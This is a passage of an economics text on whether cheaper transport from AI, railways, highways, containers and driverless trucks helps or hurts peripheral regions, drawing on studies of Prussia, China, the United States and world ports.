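Each step in the hopeful argument about AI needs more support than it usually gets. The argument is roughly that AI cuts transport and coordination costs enough to carry poor regions past the bottom of their decline, and that low wages then attract firms because nothing else keeps them in the core.

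AI lowers some costs of distance, but it would have to lower them a great deal to spread industry out again. In the simulation above, industry begins to leave the North at a trade cost of 28%. Freight, time and the border come to 74% in Anderson and van Wincoop's figures. Abolishing freight and delay would leave 44%, and abolishing language and information barriers as well would leave 27%. This comparison is not a forecast, since factories moved to East Asia when trade costs were much higher than 28% and the wage gap was much wider than 50%. In the mid-1980s, labour in Korea and Taiwan cost around 10% of the American level. But the comparison suggests that a region with wages only slightly below the core's may wait a long time for industry.

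The effect of cheaper trade also depends on how high trade costs are to begin with. The least-developed countries still face the highest ones, so they are the most likely to be on the high-cost side of the curve, where local workshops survive because imports are expensive. Cheaper trade could close those workshops long before it brings in new factories.

Low wages attract firms only while wages are a large share of costs, and AI may shrink that share. If robots and software took over enough work to cut labour's share of costs from 45% to 20%, the chair maker's saving from moving south would drop from 17% to 8%, even with the same wage gap.

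The last step, that nothing else keeps firms in the core, is probably the weakest. Even if chairs could travel between any two towns instantly and for free, buyers would still place large orders only with workshops whose owners they know. Workers would still learn from one another at the bench how to get varnish to dry evenly in damp weather. Such know-how, which people can demonstrate but can't easily write down, is called tacit knowledge. In Krugman and Venables's model, free transport closes the wage gap completely. But if a southern workshop's costs are 10% higher because it lacks these contacts and skills, workshops stop moving south while northern wages are still 24% higher. If its costs are 20% higher, no workshop has a reason to move, and the full 50% gap remains.

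Crafts and Venables expected something like this, arguing that a pool of skilled workers holds a cluster together about equally well whether freight is cheap or expensive. They also thought cheap communication could strengthen some clusters, because banks that move clerical work elsewhere can keep their expensive offices in London or New York for people who need to meet face to face. AI could weaken the ties that hold clusters together if it helps people write down tacit knowledge or judge a stranger's reliability, but cheaper freight would not.

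### What to expect under different conditions

The table shows the direction of change in the periphery as trade costs fall, first from a high level and then from an already low one.

| Condition | Trade costs start high | Trade costs are already low |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can't migrate, and firms buy from each other (Krugman and Venables; Puga) | Loses industry, and real income falls | Regains industry and catches up, usually a few places at a time |
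| Workers migrate freely and housing is plentiful (Krugman's 1991 model; Puga) | Loses industry and workers | Doesn't get them back |
| Housing is scarce, and few customers are tied to the periphery (Helpman) | Gains people | Keeps them |
| Housing is scarce, and many customers are tied to the periphery (Akamatsu and colleagues) | Smaller cities lose to larger ones | Land around the surviving cities fills up, while remote cities stay small |
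| Knowledge mostly stays local (Gaspar and Osawa) | Loses researchers and firms | Doesn't get them back |
| Knowledge travels well (Gaspar and Osawa) | Loses researchers and firms, unless knowledge travels so well that they never cluster | Regains them, sometimes suddenly |
| Goods travel freely, but trust and tacit knowledge don't (the thought experiment above) | Loses industry | Stays poorer, by as much as the missing trust and know-how add to costs |

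## Market access: what railways and highways did to the places they joined

The core-periphery model shows that cheaper transport can empty a region, but it can't tell us which real regions will lose. Railways and highways offer evidence on this, because some places got a line and others didn't. To compare them, economists need a number for how well connected each place is. The usual one is market access, the sum of all the markets a place can reach, each discounted by the cost of reaching it:

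market access of A = sum over all places B of (size of B) × τ^(−ε)

Size usually means population or income, τ is the iceberg cost between A and B, and ε is the trade elasticity. A's own market counts in full, because τ is 1 there. If ε is 4, a market behind a 100% trade cost (τ = 2) counts for a sixteenth of its size. A railway, a driverless truck and a good translation program would all enter the formula as a lower τ.

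Take a city of 100,000 people and two towns, Alder and Birch, with 20,000 each. Trade between any two of them carries a 100% cost. Then a company builds a railway between the city and Alder, which cuts the cost on that route to 25%.

| Place | Market access before the railway | Market access after |
|---|---|---|
| City | 102,500 | 109,400 |
| Alder | 27,500 | 62,200 |
| Birch | 27,500 | 27,500 |

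Alder's market access more than doubles, while the city's rises by only 7% because most of its customers were already nearby. Birch's stays the same until people start to move. If 4,000 people leave Birch for Alder, Birch's market access falls to 23,750, even though its roads haven't changed. The effect of any one line is hard to measure because a place's size depends on its market access, which in turn depends on the size of other places.

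Better market access doesn't guarantee more business, either, because the line also brings the city's goods to Alder. Suppose every place has workshops in proportion to its population, all workshops charge the same price before transport costs, and everyone spends the same amount on manufactures. Before the railway, Alder's residents spend 73% of that money on Alder's own goods. Afterwards they spend 32%. Alder's workshops sell more to the city, but their total sales still fall by about 11%. Meanwhile, the prices Alder's shoppers pay for manufactures fall by 18% on average. Even Birch's workshops lose about 3% of their sales, because the city and Alder now buy more from each other. So a railway can shrink a town's industry and still make many of its people better off, and a study of factories alone will miss that benefit.

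### From social savings to the price of farmland

The older way to value a railway ignored location. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel estimated the "social savings" of American railways by working out what it would have cost to move their 1890 freight by river, canal and wagon, then subtracting what it cost by rail. For farm products the saving came to about 2.7% of gross national product (GNP), and Fogel concluded that the United States could have grown nearly as fast without railways. Hornung's *Railroads and Growth in Prussia* (2015) cites estimates of between 4% and 25% for countries that adopted railways early.

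The social savings method assumes that the same farms would have shipped the same goods without railways, but a farmer far from navigable water might not have grown wheat for sale at all. The method also produces a single national figure, so it can't show which places gained.

Donaldson and Hornbeck (2016), in *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, revisited Fogel's question using market access. They built a database of American railways and waterways, found the cheapest freight route between each pair of counties, and calculated how each county's market access changed between 1870 and 1890. They then estimated how those changes affected the value of farmland. Land can't move, so when a new line raises the price a farmer gets for wheat, buyers bid up the price of the farm.

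Farmland values rose substantially where market access improved. Donaldson and Hornbeck estimate that removing every railway in 1890 would have cut the total value of American farmland by 60%. They find that new canals and better country roads would have recovered little of the loss, whereas Fogel had argued that these could have replaced a good part of what railways did.

The 60% loss is a share of land values, which are a stock of wealth, while Fogel's 2.7% is a share of one year's GNP. The yearly income from farmland was a small part of the economy. An earlier version of the study put the fall in land values at 64% and converted it into a loss of 3.4% of GNP a year. So Fogel's total for agriculture was not far off, but it doesn't show how much of the country's farmland depended on the railway for its value.

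### Lines built where growth was expected

Places with and without a railway are hard to compare because builders choose their routes. The Prussian government couldn't raise the money for a public network, so from 1838 private companies built lines where they expected a profit. One company planned to run its line from Cologne to Minden through Lünen, bypassing Dortmund, until Dortmund offered to build the station at its own expense and contribute 3,000 thalers. The company then added a detour of about 10 kilometres. Dortmund later became a major industrial centre, but some of that growth may have come from the same ambition that led it to make the offer. If so, a simple comparison would overstate the railway's effect.

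Hornung studied all 978 Prussian towns that held city rights in 1849 and tried to isolate the ones that got a station by luck. He left out the terminals and junctions, since companies built the railways to reach them. He then drew straight lines between these cities and marked every town within 1.5 kilometres of a line. Detours were expensive, so these towns were likely to get a station whether or not anyone expected them to grow. Hornung used their location to predict which towns had a station, and compared the towns' growth.

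In a plain comparison, towns with a station by 1848 grew 0.9 percentage points a year faster between 1849 and 1871 than towns without one. With the straight-line method, the gap is 2.1 points. Over those 22 years, the smaller gap would make a town about 22% larger than it would otherwise have been, and the larger gap would make it 59% larger. Hornung gives an overall range of 1 to 2 points. He suggests that the plain comparison understates the effect because towns with poor prospects may have lobbied hardest for a station.

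He checked the result in several ways. Towns that had a station by 1848 had grown no faster than the others between 1831 and 1837, before any line existed. Replacing the actual terminals with the cities in a national network that the economist Friedrich List had proposed in 1833 gave similar results, as did replacing the straight lines with the cheapest routes given slopes and rivers.

The design still has a weakness, because old trade roads also ran between important cities. In 1848, 59% of connected towns (leaving out terminals and junctions) were on a main road, compared with 39% of unconnected towns. Hornung adjusts for main roads, but nobody can adjust for every advantage of lying between two large cities. Companies also often ran telegraph wires beside the track, so part of the measured railway effect may come from faster messages.

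Donaldson used a different check in *Railroads of the Raj*, his study of colonial India. The government built many lines to move troops, which makes it less likely that it was picking districts with good commercial prospects. It also approved more than 40,000 kilometres of line that it never built. Donaldson found that districts on these unbuilt lines did not prosper, which suggests that officials had not simply chosen districts that were about to do so. Where the railway did arrive, farm income rose by about 16%. Increased trade accounted for 86% of that gain, which is good evidence that cheaper transport caused it.

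Railways built for military purposes don't always bring growth, though. Prussia's government later built and owned some lines, partly for military reasons, and Hornung finds they had almost no effect on the towns along them.

### Chinese highways and the towns in between

In 1990 China had essentially no limited-access highways, and less than 5% of its freight traffic went by road. By 2010 it had a national network, and more than 30% of freight traffic went by road.

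The planners of China's National Trunk Highway System wanted to connect provincial capitals and other large cities. In *Trade Integration, Market Size and Industrialization*, Faber studied the smaller counties in between, which the planners hadn't targeted. Like Hornung, he had to separate places that happened to be on the way from those chosen deliberately, so he worked out the cheapest routes between the target cities, given the terrain, and used a county's position on those routes to predict whether it got a highway.

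Gross domestic product (GDP) grew more slowly in connected counties than in similar counties without a highway, mainly because industrial output grew more slowly. Hornung found the opposite with a similar design. Faber argues that lower trade costs exposed rural industry to competition from the big cities, as in the core-periphery model. Because the Chinese economy was booming, the connected counties usually still grew, but less than they would have without the road.

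Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and Nancy Qian had reached a more positive conclusion about China, finding that being near a transport route modestly benefited the average county. Baum-Snow, Henderson and colleagues (2018), in *Does Investment in National Highways Help or Hurt Hinterland City Growth?*, attribute the disagreement to sampling, since Faber deliberately included more rural places. If highways help large places and hurt small ones, the average effect will depend on how many of each a study includes.

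Baum-Snow and colleagues tested this in 285 prefectures, the administrative units below provinces. They called a prefecture a regional primate if it had the largest population within about a day's drive, and called the rest hinterland. They measured only the length of highways within 450 kilometres of each prefecture's main city, which avoids the circularity in market access because it doesn't depend on how large the neighbours are. To avoid crediting roads with growth that planners had foreseen, they predicted each prefecture's highways from the road map of 1962, when China had a planned economy and didn't rely on roads to move goods between prefectures.

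They found that 10% more roads within 450 kilometres lowered a hinterland prefecture's population by 1.7% and raised that of a regional primate, the largest city in its region, by 1.1%. For a hinterland prefecture of 3 million people, that is about 51,000 fewer than it would otherwise have had. Regional primates gained output, especially in manufacturing, while hinterland prefectures shifted from manufacturing and services towards farming. The effect depended on whether a city was the largest in its own region, not on whether it was a provincial capital, a highway junction or large by national standards.

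The Chinese government built many of these roads to help poorer areas catch up, under programmes such as "Developing the West", but Baum-Snow and colleagues expect such roads to speed up the decline of hinterland cities, at least in population. The roads that helped shortened the trip to a seaport, and they raised output and population in cities of every rank.

Most recent models of transport networks assume that economies of scale are too weak to make industry concentrate in one place. Baum-Snow and colleagues also found that standard versions of these models didn't fit their result. They think a better model would need either the stronger scale economies of Krugman's 1991 model or a larger role for land, so that some places have a reason to specialise in farming.

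### New growth or moved growth

Even a perfect experiment would leave open whether a railway raised the total population or only moved people between towns. Suppose one of two towns of 10,000 people gets a railway, and ten years later it is 22% larger than the other. Perhaps 1,000 people moved from one town to the other, leaving populations of 11,000 and 9,000. Or perhaps the railway brought in 2,200 people who would otherwise have left the country, and the towns have 12,200 and 10,000. The gap is the same in both cases, but the railway raised the total only in the second.

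Studies that compare connected with unconnected places estimate the gap between them. But a railway also draws customers and workers from the next town, so the unconnected town doesn't show what would have happened without the railway. This would be true even if the route were chosen at random.

Hornung's population figures make the problem visible. The table averages his census data, without any adjustment for other differences between the towns.

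| Prussian towns | Growth per year, 1831–40 | Growth per year, 1849–71 |
|---|---|---|
| Terminals and junctions | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Other towns with a station by 1848 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Towns without a station in 1848 | 1.4% | 0.8% |

The ordinary towns with a station grew no faster after the railway than before it. The gap opened because growth in the other towns fell by almost half. The railway may have taken people and trade away from the towns it missed. Alternatively, bad harvests and emigration might have slowed every town had the railway not protected the ones it reached. The table doesn't show which explanation is right, and neither do Hornung's regressions, which only compare towns with each other over the same years.

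To test whether stations only drew people from neighbouring towns, Hornung compared 335 counties instead of individual towns. If stations had only done that, counties with more of them should not have become more urban. But the share of people living in towns rose more in counties that gained stations, and he estimates that new stations explain about a third of the rise in urbanisation between 1849 and 1864. This is evidence against movement only between neighbouring towns, but the towns could still have drawn people from neighbouring counties or from villages in their own county. Hornung thinks most of the newcomers came from the countryside. If so, the railway helped move people from farms to factories, which probably raised output but did little for the villages they left.

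Evidence from the American interstate highways is less favourable. Amitabh Chandra and Eric Thompson found that, outside metropolitan areas, counties on a new interstate gained economic activity while neighbouring counties lost it. The gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

Comparisons can also understate a road's benefits when some of them spread to places far from it. Congress funded a set of highways to help Appalachia, a poor mountain region in the eastern United States. Using a model of trade between counties, Jaworski and Kitchens estimated that without these highways American income would be $53.7 billion lower, but only $22 billion of the loss would fall on Appalachian counties. So nearly 60% of the benefit went to people outside the region, such as firms that could now sell to Appalachia or ship goods across it. A comparison of Appalachian counties with others would have subtracted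 those outside gains from the roads' measured benefit.

The market access approach doesn't need to divide places into connected and unconnected, because every county has some market access, and a line hundreds of kilometres away can change it. This also helps with the problem that routes were chosen deliberately, since nobody built that distant line for the county's sake. But to get from differences between counties to a national total, Donaldson and Hornbeck, like Jaworski and Kitchens, have to rely on a model, and its assumptions about how freely workers move partly determine the total. Their totals are therefore less secure than their finding that better-connected counties did better than others.

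### Which small places gained

The results for small places seem to conflict. In Prussia, much of the railway's effect came from initially small towns, some with fewer than 3,000 people in 1837. In China, small cities lost to the largest city in their region. Baum-Snow and colleagues cite a similar result from India, where Ejaz Ghani, Arti Grover Goswami and William Kerr found that new highways favoured the major cities they were built to connect.

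Part of the contradiction comes from which towns are compared. Hornung compared small towns with one another and left out the terminals and junctions, which grew fastest in the raw figures, so his results don't show that small Prussian towns gained on Berlin.

The other part probably comes from the strength of the competition. In 1849 factory workers made up only about 7% of the population even in Prussia's terminal and junction cities, so those cities had few large factories whose goods could flood the countryside, whereas Chinese cities in the 2000s had many. Small places are also more exposed to any change in transport. In the example above, 27% of Alder's market access comes from outside the town before the railway, compared with 2% of the city's. Germany's division shows the same exposure when access is lost. Redding and Sturm found that West German cities near the new border, which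 had lost many of their customers, fell behind the rest of the country, and that the smaller ones suffered more.

What a place sells matters at least as much as its size. Suppose wheat sells for $1.00 a kilo in the city. At a trade cost of 100%, a farmer near Alder gets 50 cents. When the railway cuts the trade cost to 25%, the farmer gets 80 cents, 60% more. But a city chair that costs $100 at the factory used to cost $200 in Alder and now costs $125, so an Alder workshop that needs $150 to make the same chair goes out of business. The railway therefore helps Alder if its people mostly grow wheat and hurts it if they mostly make chairs.

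This fits the evidence fairly well. The clearest gains for rural places were in farm income in India and farmland values in the United States. Rural China lost industry and moved into farming. It is harder to say whether its people were worse off. Private-sector wages in hinterland prefectures fell along with output, but goods from the cities presumably became cheaper, and the study doesn't measure those prices.

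Migration affects who benefits from a railway and whether the gains appear as higher income or a larger population. In India few people moved, so the gains stayed in the districts and raised incomes there. In Prussia, agricultural reforms early in the nineteenth century had freed workers to move, and the gains appeared as population growth. By 1871 the share of residents born elsewhere was about 13 percentage points higher in towns with a station, while birth rates were no different. Hornung estimates that factories in those towns were more than twice as large but no more numerous, so the railway seems to have let existing firms grow and hire newcomers.

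Migration helped the Prussian station towns because people moved there, but it hurts the places people leave. In the 2000s, China's household registration system, the *hukou*, still made it hard to settle in another city, yet hinterland prefectures lost population when their roads improved. They might have lost more if moving had been easier. The people who moved were not necessarily worse off, and Baum-Snow and colleagues say the country as a whole may have gained. But a local government that wants to keep its residents and tax base has reason to worry about a new highway.

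Distance from a big city also matters, though its effect isn't linear. *Transportation Networks and the Geographic Concentration of Employment* (Frye, 2021) studies American interstates between 1953 and 2016, using an old military map to predict where and when the government would build them. Employment grew faster in counties with an interstate than in counties without one. It also grew faster in neighbouring counties without an interstate if they were on the edge of a metropolitan area, where businesses can reach the city's customers and workers while paying less for land.

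Further out, this advantage disappears but the competition remains, and in China it reached far into the hinterland. At 90 kilometres an hour, the expressway speed Baum-Snow and colleagues assume, a truck covers 450 kilometres in five hours, so it could leave a city factory in the morning and deliver to a hinterland town the same afternoon. A manufacturing town at that distance is too far away to become a suburb, and the cost of the trip is too low to protect it from city factories. It probably has more to lose from cheaper road freight than a village on the edge of the city or a remote district that lives off its land.

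## Hubs and bypassed places: what the shipping container changed

Railways and highways made each kilometre cheaper, whereas the shipping container mainly made loading and unloading cheaper. This changed which ports ships used, and some famous harbours lost much of their traffic to little-known places.

### The cost of being in port

Until the 1950s, dockers loaded ships piece by piece, moving sacks, barrels and crates between the quay and the hold. Ships often spent two thirds of their time in port, and theft was common. *Estimating the effects of the container revolution on world trade* (Bernhofen, El-Sahli and Kneller, 2015) cites a truckload of medicine sent from Chicago to Nancy, France, for which port costs made up 49% of the door-to-door total and the ocean crossing only 24%.

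In 1956 Malcom McLean, a trucking entrepreneur, put 58 containers on a converted tanker and sent them from Newark to Houston. A factory could now pack a box and send it by ship, train or truck without anyone needing to open it before it reached the customer. Three years later, the first crane built for containers could lift a 40,000-pound box every three minutes, more than 40 times as much as a gang of dockers could move in the same time.

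Containers entered international trade in 1966. The table shows the changes that followed on routes from Britain and Europe, using figures Bernhofen and colleagues took from a 1972 McKinsey report.

| | 1965, before containers | 1970–71, with containers |
|---|---|---|
| Cargo moved per hour of dock labour | 1.7 tons | 30 tons |
| Journey between Europe and Australia | 70 days | 34 days |
| Insurance per ton, Australia–Europe trade | £0.24 | £0.04 |
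| European ports loading ships for Australia | 11 | 3 |

The number of ports fell from 11 to 3 because handling became faster. A ship costs money every day, whether it is sailing or tied up. Suppose a small ship carries 10,000 tons and costs $10,000 a day, while a ship twice the size costs $15,000 a day. The crossing takes ten days, and dockers or cranes handle the same tonnage per day for either ship.

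| | Small ship | Large ship |
|---|---|---|
| Days in port per crossing, loose cargo | 20 | 40 |
| Ship cost per ton, loose cargo | $30 | $37.50 |
| Days in port per crossing, containers | 2 | 4 |
| Ship cost per ton, containers | $12 | $10.50 |

The large ship costs more per ton than the small one when it carries loose cargo, because it wastes so much time in port, but it costs less when it carries containers. As the example suggests, shipowners moved to larger ships, and the average new container ship was about five times as large in 1990 as in 1960. But large ships are profitable only if they are full, so they call at fewer ports.

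Container ships need deeper water, and their terminals need space to line up containers beside the quay. The Port of Seattle quadrupled its area between 1961 and 1973, while switching to containers. San Francisco's narrow finger piers, which backed onto a densely built city, had no room for this, and much of the port's business moved across the bay to Oakland.

### How one port becomes a hub

A hub is a port that handles traffic between other places. Hubs arise from scale economies in transport, since a full ship costs much less per container than a nearly empty one.

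Suppose four ports on one coast each send 100 containers a week to each of four ports overseas. An ocean sailing costs $50,000 plus $300 per container.

- **Direct sailings.** Sixteen ships cross the ocean each week with 100 containers each. Every container costs $800.
- **One hub.** Three of the ports send their containers on short trips to the fourth, which fills one ship of 400 containers for each overseas port. The ocean leg now costs $425 per container. The short trip costs $20,000 per sailing plus $50 per container, or $100 each, and moving a container from one ship to another costs a further $100. The total is $625 for the three smaller ports and $425 for the hub.

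Everyone saves, but exporters in the hub city save most. Any of the four ports could become the hub, so a slightly deeper harbor or better location can decide which one does.

The hub depends on cheap handling, because every container from the other three ports needs an extra transfer. If that transfer cost $400, as it might with loose cargo, the hub route would cost $925 and the smaller ports would go back to direct sailings. The hub also depends on light traffic. If each port sent three times as many containers, direct sailings would cost $467 and the hub route $508. Large exporters can therefore fill their own ships, while small ones rely on a hub.

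Ganapati, Wong and Ziv (2022), in *Entrepôt*, tracked containers bound for the United States between April and October 2014 by matching ships' transponder signals with American import records. About 80% of the containers stopped in at least one other country on the way. Of these, 92% passed through one of 15 hubs, including Singapore, Egypt, the Netherlands and Panama. The average journey was 31% longer than the direct sea route, so shippers must have saved enough elsewhere to make up for the detour. Smaller countries used the hubs more than larger ones.

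It is hard to tell from this pattern whether traffic makes a route cheap or cheap routes attract traffic. Ganapati and colleagues used geography to separate the two effects. Singapore lies close to the shortest path between many European and Asian ports, so routes through it are busy for reasons unrelated to their cost. They estimate that 1% more traffic on a leg of a journey cuts that leg's cost by 0.06%. A typical journey has 2.5 legs, so 10% more traffic on all of them would cut its cost by about 1.5%.

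This effect is small, but a saving at a hub lowers costs on every route through it. In their model, better transport infrastructure in a hub country raises world welfare on average ten times as much as the same improvement elsewhere, and scale economies concentrate the gains in and around the hub. Conversely, when they model higher British trade costs after Brexit, Ireland and Iceland suffer disproportionately because they reach other markets through Britain. These results assume that shipping lines pass their savings on to customers, which they may not do where a few lines control a route.

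### How much trade the container created

In Britain, the share of suitable cargo that travelled in containers rose from 20% in 1967 to about 80% in 1973. World trade grew about sevenfold in real terms between the early 1960s and 1990, but economists disagree about how much of this growth the container caused.

Bernhofen and colleagues recorded the year in which each of 157 countries first handled containers at a port or rail terminal, then compared trade between pairs of countries that had both done so with trade between other pairs. They estimated that after 15 years containers had increased trade by 1,240% among rich countries and by 900% among all countries. The 900% figure is a tenfold increase, more than the growth of all world trade in the period. Since 122 of the 157 countries had adopted containers by 1983, the container can hardly have multiplied most countries' trade by ten.

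The number is probably so large because countries didn't adopt containers at random. In the full sample, trade between country pairs that later adopted them was already growing at a different rate, and Bernhofen and colleagues advise caution. But Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2018), in *The Local Impact of Containerization*, report as fact that containers caused trade to grow by more than 1,000%.

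A comparison between products gives a much smaller estimate. In 1968 a German engineering society classified goods by whether they fit into containers. Between rich countries that had adopted containers, trade in suitable goods grew 17.4% more than trade in unsuitable goods. Across all countries that had adopted them, the difference was 14.1%. This comparison is more convincing, although it misses any benefit that both kinds of goods shared. The estimate could also be too high because, as Bridgman (2021) points out in *Why Containerization Didn’t Reduce Ocean Shipping Costs, At First*, the tariff cuts agreed in the Kennedy Round, the trade talks of the 1960s, were concentrated in goods that fit into containers.

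Measured freight rates give only weak support to the common view that containers made shipping cheap and so increased trade. Hummels (2007), in *Transportation Costs and International Trade in the Second Era of Globalization*, found that ocean freight, as a share of the value of the goods, was not much lower than in the 1950s. Better technology had cut some costs, but others had risen, especially fuel after the oil price increases of the 1970s. Bridgman found that American freight rates didn't fall when ports adopted containers. Labour costs at major American ports also fell little, even though each docker moved far more cargo. He attributes this to market power in the ports, which kept the savings from reaching shippers for many years.

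One reply is that freight rates leave out insurance, theft and the time goods spend in transit. Hummels himself suggested that the main gain might be better service, which price indices miss. The size of that gain is uncertain. On the Australian route, containers saved 36 days. The interest saved on the cargo was about £1 a ton on goods worth £60 a ton, or less than 2% of their value. At Hummels's estimate of 0.8% of the value per day, 36 days would be worth 29%. That is probably too high for this trade, because his estimate comes from goods that shippers could also send by air. But the interest alone is too low, because it leaves out spoiled goods, missed seasons and the stock that shops must hold in case deliveries are late.

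By 2013 the freight savings were easier to see. In a study of Turkish exports cited by Brooks and colleagues, Kerem Coşar and Banu Demir found that containers cut variable shipping costs by 16% to 22%.

### Towns near a terminal and cities that host one

Like railway companies, ports invested where they expected growth, so Brooks and colleagues used the depth of American harbours in 1953 to predict which places would end up near a container port. Few ships then needed more than 30 feet of water, so extra depth was of little use until container ships arrived. Counties near very deep ports grew no faster than others between 1910 and 1950.

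Between 1950 and 2010, counties within 100 kilometres of a container port grew about 70% more than similar counties over 300 kilometres away, though the data are consistent with anything from about 19% to 140%. The extra growth fell to 33% at 100 to 200 kilometres and disappeared at about 300. In a later version of the study, Brooks, Gendron-Carrier and Rua (2024) compared these counties with other coastal counties that had ports and found that those near container ports grew twice as fast.

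The growth went mainly to places that had been sparsely populated. Among counties within 100 kilometres of a container port, those with below-median population density in 1950 grew by an extra 98%. In denser counties the estimate is 34%, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Land was cheaper in the less dense counties, and a small place gains proportionally more from access to distant markets.

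Few of the new jobs were in handling cargo. The share of employment in transport services rose by only 0.3 percentage points in the closest counties, and neither the share in manufacturing nor pay per worker changed noticeably. Most of the growth seems to have come from people and businesses of all kinds settling near the port.

Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *All aboard*, found a less favourable result for the port cities themselves. They studied 553 port cities worldwide from 1950 to 1990, counting ship movements recorded by Lloyd's, the shipping information service. Like Brooks and colleagues, they used water depth, but measured it from maps of the sea floor a few kilometres offshore, where ports rarely dredge.

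Cities with deep water attracted more ships from 1970 onwards, but not before. The increase was smaller in cities hemmed in by sea, wetland or steep slopes. The extra shipping did not detectably increase population. Doubling a city's shipping raised its population by an estimated 0.4% over forty years, with a plausible range from a 9% loss to an 11% gain.

Ducruet and colleagues explain this by the drawbacks of having a port. The ports of Antwerp and Rotterdam occupy more than 30% of their metropolitan areas. On some stretches of highway in Los Angeles, port traffic accounts for 85% of the trucks. In Hong Kong, more than half of sulphur dioxide emissions come from shipping. Better access to markets makes a city more attractive, but the lost land, noise and pollution make it less so, and on average the two effects roughly cancel out.

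The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The area within 100 kilometres of a terminal includes many towns that get cheaper shipping without giving up land or breathing the fumes. In a later policy summary, Ducruet, Juhász and colleagues (2025) conclude that nearby cities gain from ports even though the host cities don't grow. The comparisons also differ, since Brooks and colleagues mostly compare places near the coast with places inland, while Ducruet and colleagues compare port cities with each other. American cities may also have responded more strongly than others, because the estimated effect on population turns slightly negative when North America is left out.

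Ducruet and colleagues estimate that containers raised world welfare by 3.4%. The extra land that ports used cost 0.28% of world output, which reduced the gain by about 8%. These figures are rougher than the findings about ships and depth because they come from a model in which every city produces one distinctive good and workers can move within their country but not abroad.

### Manhattan and Newark

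In 1956 Manhattan was the largest port in the world. Its finger piers were in the middle of the city, near the factories and warehouses that used them, and it had many experienced dockers. New York was reluctant to spend much on an untested technology. Shipping lines that wanted to use containers often had to start from small ports and pay for their own cranes, and Newark, across the harbour, had the space they needed. Manhattan never built a container terminal and no longer handles freight. Of the ten largest American ports in 1955, only Norfolk and Los Angeles were still in the top ten about sixty years later.

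Few people foresaw what the container would change. In the late 1950s the economist Benjamin Chinitz predicted that containers would help New York's factories by letting them ship goods to the South more cheaply. He expected no effect on clothing, the region's largest manufacturing industry, because transport costs mattered little to it. Today the Macy's store on Herald Square can buy a dress more cheaply from Malaysia than from the nearby garment district. Chinitz had not considered how cheaper shipping would help New York's competitors.

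The New York region kept its port. Ducruet and colleagues treat New York and neighbouring Elizabeth, where some of the new terminals stood, as a single city, so the move across the harbour doesn't appear as a loss in their results. Port cities elsewhere had similar moves, and new terminals were on average nine kilometres further from the city centre than the old ones. A dockworker who lived beside a Manhattan pier could lose their job even though the region's trade was growing.

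Manhattan had an advantage because it could bring many workers and a lot of cargo together in one place. Once handling cargo took few workers, its central location mostly meant high rents. Other places could lose their advantage in the same way if technology reduces the labour needed to handle goods or documents. For example, a city that processes a region's customs forms because its clerks know the rules would lose that advantage if software filled in the forms.

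The gains went to places that made several other investments at once. Containers were of little use without cranes, large ships, rail terminals and a standard box size, which the International Organization for Standardization agreed on only in 1964. Ten years passed between McLean's first voyage and the first international service. From 1968 to 1973 the United States spent about $8 billion, in 2015 prices, on container ports. Thirty-five of the 157 countries in Bernhofen and colleagues' study still had no container facilities in 1990. Trade grew less after adoption in poorer countries, possibly because their roads and railways couldn't carry the boxes inland. Driverless trucks and automated cranes may likewise do less for regions that lack the roads, warehouses and rules needed to use them.

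Even a successful hub may keep few jobs. When a docker moves 30 tons an hour instead of 1.7, a port needs about 18 times as much cargo to employ the same number of dockers. It also needs more land for its yards. A city with expensive land may therefore gain from losing its port. Ducruet and colleagues simulated a large programme of Chinese investment in ports across Asia, Africa and Europe that excluded Singapore. In the simulation, Singapore lost about half its shipping, but its GDP rose by 1% because land moved from the port to more productive businesses. The model overstates this gain because it lets landowners convert a terminal at no cost. A poorer port city with few other uses for its waterfront would probably gain less from losing its ships, and might well be worse off.

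## Self-driving trucks and automated ports: estimates of who gains from cheaper freight

The container changed ports and ships far more than it changed trucks. Yang (2022) points out in *(Don't) Take Me Home* that freight trains have grown longer and ships larger, so each worker moves more cargo, but a truck still needs one driver per load. Trucks carry over 80% of domestic shipments in the United States. Software that replaces the driver could therefore lower the cost of most American trade, and several economists have tried to work out which places would benefit.

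### Driverless freight in late 2026

In May 2025 the Pittsburgh company Aurora began carrying customers' freight between Dallas and Houston in driverless trucks. Within weeks Paccar, which made the trucks, asked Aurora to put observers back in the cabs. Aurora eventually avoided this by buying trucks from another manufacturer, International, and having an engineering firm install its equipment in them. Transport Topics' *Aurora advances third-generation hardware work* (2026) reports that Aurora had 25 trucks operating on 29 July 2026, only a handful of them from International, and planned to have a couple of hundred by the end of the year. In the second quarter the company earned $2 million in revenue and lost $270 million.

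Aurora's network has grown faster than its fleet. In February 2026 it announced a threefold expansion to 10 routes, including a 1,000-mile run from Fort Worth to Phoenix (Transport Topics, *Aurora Expands Driverless Network for Runs to Phoenix*, 2026). Competitors are also concentrated in Texas, where Waabi began carrying food and consumer goods for a trucking firm in October. Volvo plans to start running trucks without drivers in early 2027.

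Self-driving trucking is still tiny. Aurora's trucks had driven 440,000 miles by June 2026 (Paxton, 2026, *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*). By comparison, American highway inspectors checked 1.8 million different tractors (the front part of a truck, which pulls the trailer) in 2019.

Regulation differs by state. Ariel Wolf, a lawyer at Venable (2026), contrasts California, which makes companies earn permits in stages, with the approach of at least 26 other states. CCJ, a trucking magazine, reports that Kodiak, another developer, must drive at least 500,000 miles in California with a safety driver before it can test without one. The federal government has removed some smaller obstacles. In October 2026 it allowed driverless trucks, for five years, to use warning beacons instead of the triangles drivers set out after a breakdown, according to Transport Topics' *Autonomous Truck News*.

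AVIA, the industry's lobby group, told the US Senate that the lack of a national framework holds American firms back against Chinese competitors, a claim that serves the industry's interests. The difference in driver pay between the two countries may matter more for economic geography. Chinese drivers earn less than American ones, so replacing them saves less per mile, and the case for driverless trucks in China depends more on keeping the trucks in use.

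So far customers may not be saving much either. Aurora wants more than $2 a mile for a full service, in which it runs the truck, and more than $0.85 a mile for the software alone, according to 中财网's *Aurora二季巨亏2.7亿 自动驾驶卡车每英里定价曝光* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Running a truck with a driver cost about $1.55 a mile in 2019. Yang reports that freight later cost up to 40% more than before the pandemic, which would bring that figure to as much as $2.17. A full-service price above $2 is therefore close to what shippers already pay. The savings from containers took years to reach shippers, and the same could happen with self-driving trucks.

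### What changes when nobody drives

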